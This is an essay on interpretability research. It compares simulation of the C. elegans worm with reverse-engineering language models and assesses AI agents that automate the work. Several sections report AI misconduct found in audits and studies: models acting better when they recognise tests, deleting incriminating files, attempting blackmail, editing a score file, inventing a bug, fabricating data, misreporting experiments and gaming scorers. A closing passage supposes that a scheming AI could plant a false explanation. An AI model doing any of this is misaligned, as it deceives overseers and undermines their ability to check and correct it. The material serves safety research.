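Since the atlas, researchers have made progress on parts of the worm. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a simulation of a core group of neurons that control forward and backward movement. But even with more complete diagrams of both sexes, Emmons (2024) writes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* that the functions of many neurons are still unknown. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) compares groups of neurons derived from a simulation with groups derived from the atlas. The two groupings differ, but the data sets cover different neurons, so they can't be compared directly.

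Part of the difficulty is that researchers collected the wiring, gene activity and neural recordings from different worms. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* also considers the existing data sets too small to model the whole worm, and argues for running several kinds of experiment on the same animals. In *CeDNe*, Moza and Zhang (2025) introduce software for combining existing data, because the field had no common framework for doing so.

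Haspel and colleagues think a large enough effort could now succeed. They estimate that one automated setup could test about 50,000 worms a year, enough to measure the effects of stimulating every pair of neurons. But maps of structure are still improving faster than knowledge of function. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm diagram to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. It still describes inferring function from structure as unsolved.

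### Bargmann's reply to the sceptics

Some neuroscientists have concluded that the diagram taught them very little. In a 2012 debate, Anthony Movshon of New York University said that it "by itself has not explained anything", and that nobody had a comprehensive model of how the worm produces its behaviour. Cornelia Bargmann, who had studied the worm for more than two decades, disagreed. She told Scientific American that much of what people know about the worm's rapid behaviours came "through and with the connectome", and that her group consults it for hypotheses in every experiment.

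Martin Chalfie's work in the 1980s supports her. A worm wriggles backwards when touched on the head and forwards when touched on the tail. Chalfie used the diagram and earlier findings to predict which neurons were responsible for each response. He then destroyed those neurons with a laser, and the results confirmed his predictions. He said that without the diagram, he wouldn't have known which cells were connected.

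Fly researchers have since had similar successes with much larger diagrams. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) describes a group of visual neurons that earlier researchers had divided into two types. The wiring revealed a third type and suggested that the neurons belong to a circuit for detecting shapes and edges. Recordings from living flies later supported this. Kyllmann and Keesey still consider connectomes necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system.

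Bargmann and Movshon are mostly talking about different goals. She can cite explanations of particular behaviours, while he can point out that no one has explained the worm as a whole. Touch responses are also among the easiest behaviours to explain, because the path from sensation to movement is short. Bargmann herself opposed a huge project to map larger brains because she thought researchers were "not quite good enough" at reading connectomes.

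### A worm's nervous system in a fly's body

If researchers make up for the missing data by training a simulation until it behaves like the animal, the result can be misleading. *The digital sphinx* (2026), a University of Washington study, shows how. It responds to Eon Systems, a company that claimed to have "uploaded" a fly's brain.

The researchers built a network from the worm's connectome and connected it to a simulated fly. They routed signals from sensors in the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons at random, regardless of what those neurons normally sense. A second network turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. They trained only this second network, rewarding it when the legs moved like a real fly's.

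The simulated fly walked realistically, with well-coordinated legs. But worms have no legs, and a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than the worm has neurons in total. The model explains neither animal, because the second network had learned to turn whatever activity it received into walking.

Reviewers of the paper agreed with its warning but wanted stronger evidence. The researchers claimed that a random network would have worked as well as the worm's wiring, and one reviewer asked them to test this. Another doubted that the model was completely meaningless, because worms and flies both need rhythmic signals to move and the worm's wiring might supply a useful rhythm. That reviewer also asked how the researchers could have recognised a bad model if they hadn't known it was bad from the start.

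People who study language models face this last problem all the time. The random-network test would help, as a similar test did with sparse autoencoders. Testing a model under new conditions could also help. For example, if destroying a neuron stops a real worm from moving backwards, removing that neuron from a simulated worm should do the same.

Zanichelli and colleagues use "simulation" for a model that produces the same outputs as a brain, and "emulation" for one that produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. Similarly, an explanation of a neural network can match the network's outputs without being faithful to what causes them.

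### Predicting the worm's neurons from recordings

Another approach is to ignore the wiring and learn directly from recordings of neural activity. In *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System*, Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues combined eight data sets covering 284 worms and trained several kinds of artificial network to predict each neuron's activity about two thirds of a second ahead. Each doubling of the data improved predictions by a similar amount. The trend was much the same across the data sets, even though some worms were moving freely and others were immobilised or asleep.

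The models had trouble beating the simple rule of predicting that nothing will change, because a neuron's activity usually changes little in such a short time. The rule's average squared error was 0.0354, and a linear model's was 0.0353. Only recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier activity, did noticeably better. No model could predict the worm's activity accurately over long periods. To predict further ahead, a model has to use its own predictions as input, so early errors affect all later predictions.

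More recordings would probably help, as Simeon and colleagues expect, but their trend is for next-step prediction error, so it doesn't show how much data a faithful long-run simulation would need. Even a perfect predictor would leave much of the original problem unsolved, because researchers would still have to work out how the artificial network manages to behave like a worm.

### A base rate for the next five years

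Haspel and colleagues would count the worm project as a success if researchers had a simulation that reproduced all the worm's basic behaviours and responded to any stimulation as real worms do. By that standard, 40 years have passed since the wiring diagram without success. A simple way to turn this record into a forecast is to assume that success is no likelier now than at any earlier time, and that today could equally well fall at any point in the whole wait. The wait will end within five years only if the 40 years so far make up at least 40/45, or eight ninths, of it. The chance of that is one in nine, or about 11%. In general, after T years without success, the chance of success in the next t years is:

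t / (T + t)

In 2011, the formula would have given a 26% chance of success by 2020, a better forecast than Dalrymple's near certainty. But the result depends heavily on the choice of starting year.

| Start of the wait | Years without success | Chance in the next 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Worm wiring diagram, 1986 | 40 | 11% |
| OpenWorm, 2011 | 15 | 25% |
| Worm signal atlas, 2023 | 3 | 63% |
| Olah's work on explaining neurons from weights, 2018 | 8 | 38% |

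Someone who thinks simulating the worm became feasible only with recent tools has a reason to use a later date. But the 63% in the third row is still hard to take seriously, since it is high only because just three years of failure have passed since that date. The formula also assumes that success will come eventually, so after eight years it would give an attempt to build a perpetual motion machine the same 38% as Olah's programme.

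Years may also be a poor measure of effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating brains of any kind. If researchers did as much useful work on the worm in the next five years as in the previous 40, counting work instead of years would raise the chance from 11% to 50%. The 11% is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about the worm, but it shouldn't carry much weight against specific evidence about new tools.

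### Whether artificial networks are easier to understand

The 11% is an even weaker guide to artificial networks, because researchers who study them start with much of the information worm researchers are trying to obtain. A computer chip is a useful third case because people can measure everything in it and already know how it works.

| | Worm | MOS 6502 chip | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
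| Size | 302 neurons, about 7,000 connections | 3,510 transistors | Billions of weights or more |
| Effect of each connection | Mostly estimated | Known | Known exactly |
| Signals outside the wiring | Many | None | None inside the network |
| Experiments | Slow, on animals that differ | Unlimited in simulation | Unlimited, on exact copies |
| Origin | Evolution | Human design | Training |

A faithful simulation of the worm would be a major achievement, but anyone with a language model's weights file can get the equivalent by copying it. OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm, was held back by missing data on which connections excite or inhibit, how strong they are, and what the chemicals drifting between neurons do. Language models have no real counterpart to these gaps, so the slow progress on the worm mostly doesn't show how long it takes to understand a network once all the data are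 available.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether standard neuroscience methods could reveal how a chip works when data are not the limiting factor. They studied the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I computer, in a simulation accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the three games as the chip's behaviours.

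In one experiment, Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked whether three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Only some of the games needed the remaining 385. A careless researcher might call one that only Donkey Kong needed a "Donkey Kong transistor", when it performs some basic operation, such as part of an addition, that happens to matter for that game. An analysis of the wiring also sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. Jonas and Kording found plenty of structure but did not come close to the account that computer science students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers accordingly.

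Ablating part of a neural network is the same kind of experiment as removing a transistor, and it can mislead in the same way. But Jonas and Kording note that their results might have been more meaningful if they had isolated one function by making the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers can often isolate a function in a language model by writing prompts that differ in only one respect. They can also test a detailed hypothesis by swapping activations between inputs, so they aren't limited to the methods that failed on the chip.

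The chip is also encouraging because people understand it completely. Most of the time they can ignore individual transistors and think about larger parts, such as the unit that does arithmetic. But engineers designed the chip in layers that people could follow. Olah hopes that training gives a network similarly organised layers of meaning, even though nobody designed them, but we can't tell from the chip whether it does.

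Jonas and Kording advised testing methods first on complex systems that people already understand. Interpretability researchers can do this by building networks with known mechanisms and checking whether their tools find those mechanisms. Jonas and Kording didn't conclude that understanding brains is hopeless, and Kording also co-wrote the proposal to reverse-engineer the worm.

Language models are harder to reverse-engineer than the worm mainly because they are larger. A model with a trillion weights has about 140 million times as many connections as the worm. But even a small network can be hard to explain with full access to its weights. ARC still can't fully explain its 432-weight network, which has far fewer connections than the worm. If worm researchers learned the sign and strength of every connection, they might soon have a working simulation and still spend years trying to explain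 it.

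## What the long-term research has produced along the way

Biologists have learned a lot from the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans while trying to simulate the animal, though they still can't do so faithfully. Ambitious reverse-engineering of neural networks could likewise be worth funding for what it produces before anyone completely understands a frontier model. That depends on whether researchers using simpler methods, without aiming for complete understanding, would have got the same useful results anyway.

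### Making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of tests

The best-known practical result comes from Anthropic's 2025 pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11%. But in over 80% of cases, Sonnet 4.5's output included a statement that it seemed to be in a test, so the auditors couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real.

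The simplest remedy is to discard the runs in which the model mentions a test. That would have left fewer than 20 runs, and even 20 runs without misbehaviour are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Discarding runs also doesn't help if the model recognises a test without saying so.

The auditors instead tried to suppress the recognition with steering vectors. To make one, they recorded the model's activations at the end of the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those for "The following is a real scenario." They then steered the model in the opposite direction at every token. They made four vectors this way and took ten more from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), including features labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream".

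All 14 vectors made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often. Most produced misbehaviour in 1–5% of the scenarios or in none, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Nanda's summary that steering revealed misalignment "at a rate of roughly 8%" therefore gives the top of the range. Luck may explain some of that high rate, because if every vector had a true rate of 4% and the results were independent, the highest of the 14 would typically be 7% or 8%.

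The effect also varied between sets of scenarios. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In a set about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. Recognising tests may therefore explain much of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on the first 100 scenarios, but it explains little of the improvement on research sabotage.

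### Whether the steering caused the misbehaviour

A steering vector might create bad behaviour instead of revealing it. To check whether any strong steering would do this, the auditors steered Sonnet 4.5 along ten random SAE features and found no misbehaviour. This doesn't rule out a vector that combines awareness of tests with something else, such as attention to ethics. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility but considers it unlikely, partly because the prompts behind its four paired vectors don't mention good or bad behaviour.

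The toy network for dogs, cars and boats shows how such a side effect can arise. If a picture contains only a car, the two neurons hold (−0.5, 0.87). Subtracting the "dog" direction, (1, 0), even though there is no dog to remove, changes this to (−1.5, 0.87) and raises the "car" output from 1 to 1.5.

Suppressing the feature for "fake or suspicious content" might make a model worse at noticing both tests and fraud, because the feature makes words such as "fraud" more likely. The evidence from the transcripts is mixed. In one, the steered model used forbidden customer data while writing that this violated the policy, so it could still recognise wrongdoing. In another, it deleted incriminating files without first reasoning about whether it should, which was unusual even for misbehaviour. Anthropic thinks the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning somewhat.

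The auditors also found some evidence that doesn't depend on steering. They ran an earlier version of the model 1,000 times and looked at the runs in which it hadn't mentioned a test. The natural activity of four features related to fakery and AI safety predicted which of these runs would go wrong, but only slightly better than chance.

Researchers could check this better with a model if they already knew how it behaves outside tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* mentions training models to act differently under evaluation. If steering makes such a model behave in a test as it does in normal use, and no worse, researchers have good reason to trust the method.

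Nanda uses the Sonnet 4.5 case to argue for pragmatic work. Partial understanding was enough, and he says the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, despite the effort the field had put into SAEs. The project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. But his claim that Sonnet 4.5 deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass the tests goes further than the evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model wanted to fool its evaluators, and suspects that recognising a test may simply remind it of its principles.

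The same case supports the argument for deeper understanding. Nobody knows everything the vectors changed, so it is unclear whether the right figure is 8%, 2% or zero. To find out, researchers would need to trace how recognising a test affects whether the model behaves well, and Anthropic suggests using circuit-finding methods. That would take far more understanding than the auditors had, but much less than a complete account of the model.

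### The hidden-objective auditing game

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, several teams found a secret goal that had been planted in a model. The model treated the reward models used in its training (automated graders that score answers) as having certain biases, such as preferring answers that recommend bottled water or recipes that contain chocolate. It tailored its answers to these biases and hid this from users.

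Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent. In one example from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), the agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. In the standard setup, the agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. If attempts were independent, ten would have about a 75% chance of including at least one success, but someone would still have to recognise the right answer.

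Testing with one planted goal can't show which tools work best in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator chatted with each model, usually with one additional tool, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses at the hidden behaviour was right.

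| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes many openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second AI sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes the starts of many answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

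The three best tools don't look inside the model. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. Some other internal tools helped with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, provided they had the weaker kind of training against confessing. On those models, internal tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Internal tools made almost no difference with models trained on example conversations.

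These results weaken the case that auditors will need SAEs, but they depend on the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that provided good evidence didn't necessarily help the model. It sometimes used the tools too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. An expert might do better with the same tools.

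### Features behind emergent misalignment

SAEs did better in OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of examples of bad advice in a single field. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

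To find out why, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's activity before and after the fine-tuning, on 44 questions that tended to bring out the misbehaviour. They picked 1,000 features whose activity had increased, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misbehaviour most strongly. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The bad advice probably strengthened a type of character the model had already learned, along with that character's other habits.

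The feature also gave an early warning. Its activity had already risen substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the behavioural tests first detected misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. This is an advantage over testing behaviour alone, but it's not clear what a warning at 5% means. The model might have misbehaved too rarely for the tests to catch, or the feature might have responded to bad data that did no harm at that level.

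Simpler methods could do much of the rest. When the researchers trained a reasoning model to give bad answers, its chain of thought sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, which suggests the same explanation. GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning, though, and OpenAI warns that chains of thought may not remain useful for understanding future models. Fine-tuning a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. In OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, steering with a feature for the usual assistant character brought the score below 1%, so steering worked about as well as fine-tuning.

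Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues say they made progress more quickly with SAEs than with simpler ways of finding directions in a model. They also ranked features using only the training data, without the questions known to cause trouble. The toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100, so someone reading the labels might have found them without knowing what to look for. The researchers note that this was a fairly easy case because the fine-tuning was brief and the misbehaviour was obvious.

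This is probably the best example of a practical benefit from the ambitious programme. Researchers had developed SAEs partly because they hoped to list everything a model represents, and without that hope they might not have built dictionaries with millions of entries so soon. The work needed only an imperfect dictionary for one layer.

### Reading words the model doesn't say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced another tool, which improves on the logit lens. The logit lens takes activations from a middle layer and converts them into scores for words as if they came from the last layer. This fails if the two layers store concepts differently. Suppose the middle layer stores "fake" as (1, 0), while the last layer stores "fake" as (0, 1) and "the" as (1, 0). The logit lens would then read "fake"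 as "the".

The new tool, the Jacobian lens, corrects for this. The researchers measured how small changes at a middle layer affect the last layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in last layer / change in middle layer)

The lens multiplies the middle layer's activations by a matrix, J, before converting them into word scores. In the example, J would swap the two numbers, turning (1, 0) into (0, 1), which gives the correct word, "fake". The lens lists words that the model is inclined to output at some point, even if it never does.

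Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to repeat the experiment on awareness of tests. In a scenario that tempts Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, they ablated the directions for words such as "fictional", "simulation" and "fake". The model then called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), up from none. In most of the other runs, it still refused for ethical reasons.

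This supports the 2025 result using a different method. Removing a direction also can't push the model too far the other way, whereas subtracting "dog" did so in the toy network. But it may remove more than awareness of tests. The word "fake" also appeared when Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to invent one, so removing its direction might make a model less aware of its own dishonesty.

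The invented bug comes from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026. The audit gives some idea of how much the Jacobian lens could add to the evidence in system cards. When asked to improve a system's performance score, Opus 4.6 edited the file that held the score, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers. The match is striking, but anyone reading the transcript could see the edit.

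The lens is more useful when a transcript doesn't show what the model noticed. In an earlier audit, Claude Opus 4.5 did not mention fabricated search results about Anthropic. It could have missed them, but the lens showed "fake" and "injection", which suggests it recognised an attempt to manipulate it and left the results out on purpose.

On the model from the hidden-objective game, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even when someone asked for 17 times 23. The logit lens showed neither word, and neither appeared in a version of the model without the hidden goal. However, the researchers already knew which words mattered. An auditor would have had to pick them out of a list of 25 that also included ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

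The lens is also limited to single tokens, and some of its output makes no sense. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that it would reveal all misaligned thinking. Nor does the lens explain how the network computes the concepts that the lens finds. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can at least try the method.

The research also suggested a new way to train models. If models reason silently with words they might say later, teaching a model what to say when interrupted could change how it acts when nobody interrupts. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted and asked for them. On a test of whether it admitted inventing a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect during the test. Ablating the directions for ethical words raised the score to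 0.22, which is good evidence that the training worked as they had predicted. They compared the trained model only with the original, so the result doesn't show that this method is better than training on examples of honest answers.

Bau hopes that interpretability will also teach people things no human knew. In a suggestive example from Gurnee and colleagues, the lens showed words for a protein's biological function when Sonnet 4.5 read the protein's raw sequence. This isn't a scientific discovery, because the researchers could only recognise a correct answer if they already knew the function. For a discovery, they would need to find a claim new to biologists and confirm it by experiment. They should also check whether the model would have given the same answer if asked directly.

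### What would be left if the bet failed

Researchers will still have the tools even if nobody ever completely understands a frontier model, though they could have made some of the most useful ones without aiming for complete understanding. Making a basic steering vector, for example, only requires subtracting a model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another. SAEs depended much more on the ambitious programme, and their results have been mixed. They helped researchers explain emergent misalignment but did little to help the investigator in *AuditBench*.

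Findings may outlast the tools that produced them. Developers now have good reason to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, and whether a little bad data has strengthened an unpleasant persona. These findings could change how developers test and train future models, even if the specific features researchers found don't carry over to them.

The value of trained researchers is the hardest to measure. Nanda says people who have worked on mechanistic interpretability are good at testing explanations of a model's behaviour when nobody knows the right answer. He thinks they were the best people to study Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, even though he doesn't count that study as mechanistic interpretability. But researchers could presumably learn many of the same skills on pragmatic projects, and nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of training.

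None of these results required anyone to understand a model completely, which is encouraging for interpretability as a whole but less so for the ambitious version of it. Someone who wants only the by-products should probably fund pragmatic work, which aims at them directly. Still, the by-products make the long-term bet easier to justify. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of pragmatic work produces ten units of benefit and a year of ambitious work produces six along the way. The chance of eventually reaching complete understanding then has to be worth only four units, rather than ten, for the ambitious work to match the pragmatic work. By-products could therefore provide a substantial part of the bet's value, but showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism would still require complete understanding.

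## Whether AI researchers could compress decades of work

Completely understanding a frontier model might take human researchers decades, but only a few years if AI systems did most of the work. Nanda doubts that current research will lead to highly reliable safeguards, but he makes an exception for this case. He calls "thousands of years of mech interp geniuses in a data center" a crazy anomaly that he can't reason about well, and thinks it reasonably likely to happen before anyone builds superintelligence. By 2026, AI agents could run interpretability experiments and label features cheaply, but they were much worse at deciding what to try next and whether to believe a result.

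### The part that doesn't speed up

Suppose the whole programme would take people 30 years, and AI can do 80% of it 20 times faster. The 24 years of accelerated work then take 1.2 years, but the other six years still take six, so the total is 7.2 years. In general:

years needed = 30 × (share not accelerated + share accelerated / speed-up)

| Share of the work that AI accelerates | 5 times faster | 20 times faster | Instantly |
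|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 years | 15.8 years | 15 years |
| 80% | 10.8 years | 7.2 years | 6 years |
| 95% | 7.2 years | 2.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 99% | 6.2 years | 1.8 years | 0.3 years |

If AI can do only 80% of 30 years of work, the total will be at least six years, however fast the AI is. If the AI does its share at five times human speed, the total is 10.8 years. Either raising its share to 95% or quadrupling its speed would cut that to 7.2 years.

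The slow part could also grow. If it is mostly checking, and AI results take twice as long to check because the mistakes in them are more convincing, the 7.2 years become 13.2. Hiring more people to check in parallel would help, but less so with a conceptual problem that someone has to solve before the rest can begin.

AI may also bring the deadline closer. The forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most research on making AI more capable will become ten times faster before safety research does, mainly because capabilities research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering. Its author spent only about a week on the forecast and warns that it is very uncertain. If the forecast is right, then during the 7.2 years that interpretability needs, capabilities researchers could do work that would take 72 years at today's pace.

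### Experiments and labels

The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* calls interpretability a "dream problem" for AI researchers, because most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and ablation can test many of the claims. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* says the company was already using agents for such experiments in 2025. One agent, asked to find interesting SAE features in a genomics model, rediscovered a feature for ribosomal RNA that human researchers had reported. Goodfire also likes to give several agents the same question, and counts agreement as replication. But copies of one model may share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people.

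Labelling features is already cheap. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that does it as part of the research programme SPAR, and report that it costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature on a small Gemma model. At that price, labelling a billion features would cost $390 million to $1.7 billion, which the largest AI companies could afford.

The labels are often wrong, though. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined 50 labels from Delphi, a standard tool that prompts a language model to describe a feature based on text that activates it. They rejected 19. Some were too broad or too narrow, and others described the preceding text when the feature actually helped predict the next word. At the same rate, a billion labels would include 380 million faulty ones, and checking a random sample wouldn't show which they were.

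Their own agent could test hypotheses and steer the model, but it did no better on the usual scores, which measure whether another language model can use a label to predict what activates the feature. On 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6%, Delphi 83.8% and human experts 67.6%. One expert's label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59% at predicting which sentences would activate the feature. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human labels were more accurate but too complicated for the scoring model to apply. This isn't certain, because they judged the labels by their own criteria. But the agent clearly adapted to the scorer, once rewording a label 45 times to try to improve its score by 2%.

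Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, are more optimistic. Their agent tests a feature's label on new text and revises it. For example, it found that a feature labelled as knowledge of technology actually responded to informal French. With the two stronger models they tried, a revised label beat the original for about 80% of features. But the agent could make up to four revisions, and if all five labels were equally good, a revision would still come first 80% of the time by chance. The agent also decided what to revise using the same measures that ranked the labels.

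### Explaining circuits

Automatic methods can already find many of the components that matter for a chosen task. Explaining what those components do is harder. On Khan and colleagues' benchmark of ready-made circuits, the best scores were 79% for choosing a component's role from five options and 83% for describing the circuit's overall task. Written descriptions of individual components scored at most 0.59 out of 1.

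The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but had trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, yet only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Khan and colleagues also tried Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their step-by-step procedure. It intervened on the model's internals in only 15 of 31 cases. In four cases, it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model.

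Success on the benchmark poorly predicted success at explaining a more realistic circuit, one that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at describing the benchmark's tasks, but it explained only one of this circuit's ten components correctly and got seven wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight correctly and two partly. This is only one circuit, so the ranking may not mean much, but explaining eight components correctly is impressive because nobody designed Llama to be easy to understand.

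Researchers may also overestimate agents by testing them on problems people have already solved. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent six published circuit analyses to reproduce, and its explanations looked competitive with the experts'. But Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, could recite the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small from memory, including individual head numbers, though it never mentioned recognising the task during the investigation. Its explanations did get much worse when the researchers heavily scrambled its experimental results, so it wasn't relying on memory alone.

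The human answers weren't always right either. Earlier researchers had described one head in another model as attending to the previous token, but that token received the most attention in only 42% of the cases Haklay and colleagues checked. They therefore suggest a test that needs no human answer. If two heads supposedly do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The test can show whether an agent has grouped heads sensibly, but not whether it has described them correctly.

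### Good engineering and poor judgement

Agents seem to find it harder to develop a new idea when the first attempts fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about describing and controlling a language model's personas, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was prepared for. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and extra money for experiments.

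The agents did almost all the engineering themselves, including fixing problems with rented GPUs and running hundreds of experiments and checks. But the original authors reviewed the two resulting papers and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

Both agents began with ideas much like the paper's, then dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One found that a few signals from the model's internals didn't work and concluded that no internal signal would, which a reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws during the work, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

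This would be a serious weakness in ambitious reverse-engineering, where most early attempts fail and a few negative results are weak evidence of what a network represents. But two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems when they gave it one of the questions, but they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, so the results may soon be out of date.

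### What agents can do with a score to improve

AI researchers do much better when someone has already defined success. In the Anthropic-led study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. For each kind, five agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and built on one another's results. For all ten, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

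For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts. But starting from a human idea didn't help the agents. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

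In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, close to the released model's 72%. So agents may be able to help align their successors, at least on measurable problems.

The agents mostly improved on known methods. For flattery, 98% of their proposals used one basic approach that was already prominent in the literature. This works when a score shows which variation is best, but every method still scores zero on the strictest measures of interpretability, so an agent can't use them to tell whether a change helped. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao suggests that good metrics and steady work to raise the scores could produce a fully interpretable model like GPT-1. Agents might do much of that work once the metrics exist. If the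 metrics are bad, agents will probably produce more explanations like "The phrase 'so far'", which score well but leave things out.

Nanda suspects that AI labour would do more good elsewhere, such as in AI control or scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise more capable AI. Chen and colleagues' results partly support him, since their agents reduced deception without anyone explaining the models' internals. But Chen and colleagues also note that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Ambitious interpretability is meant to help most with such failures.

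### Whether anyone could trust the results

AI researchers make mistakes that are easy to miss. Goodfire has seen agents invent data when a bug blocked them, present poor results as "meaningful signal", and accept a perfect score that came from an error. The company considers human checking the main bottleneck. A second AI can catch some of these mistakes, but agents have claimed that experiments included ablations when the code showed otherwise, according to *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*. The talk concludes that the field must automate some of the checking but doesn't yet have the tools to check the automated checkers.

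Relying on AI researchers could go badly even if nobody acts in bad faith. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident they had aligned the next model when they hadn't.

Deliberate sabotage would be harder to find. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score and weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. A scheming AI could explain nearly all of a network correctly and give a false account of the one part that mattered. Suppose its account contains a million explanations, and people recheck 1,000 at random. If 2.4% are wrong by accident, the checkers will find about 24 mistakes. If only one is wrong, on purpose,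 they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Tests that cover the whole account and don't depend on who wrote it would be a much better safeguard, but current versions can't catch every wrong explanation.

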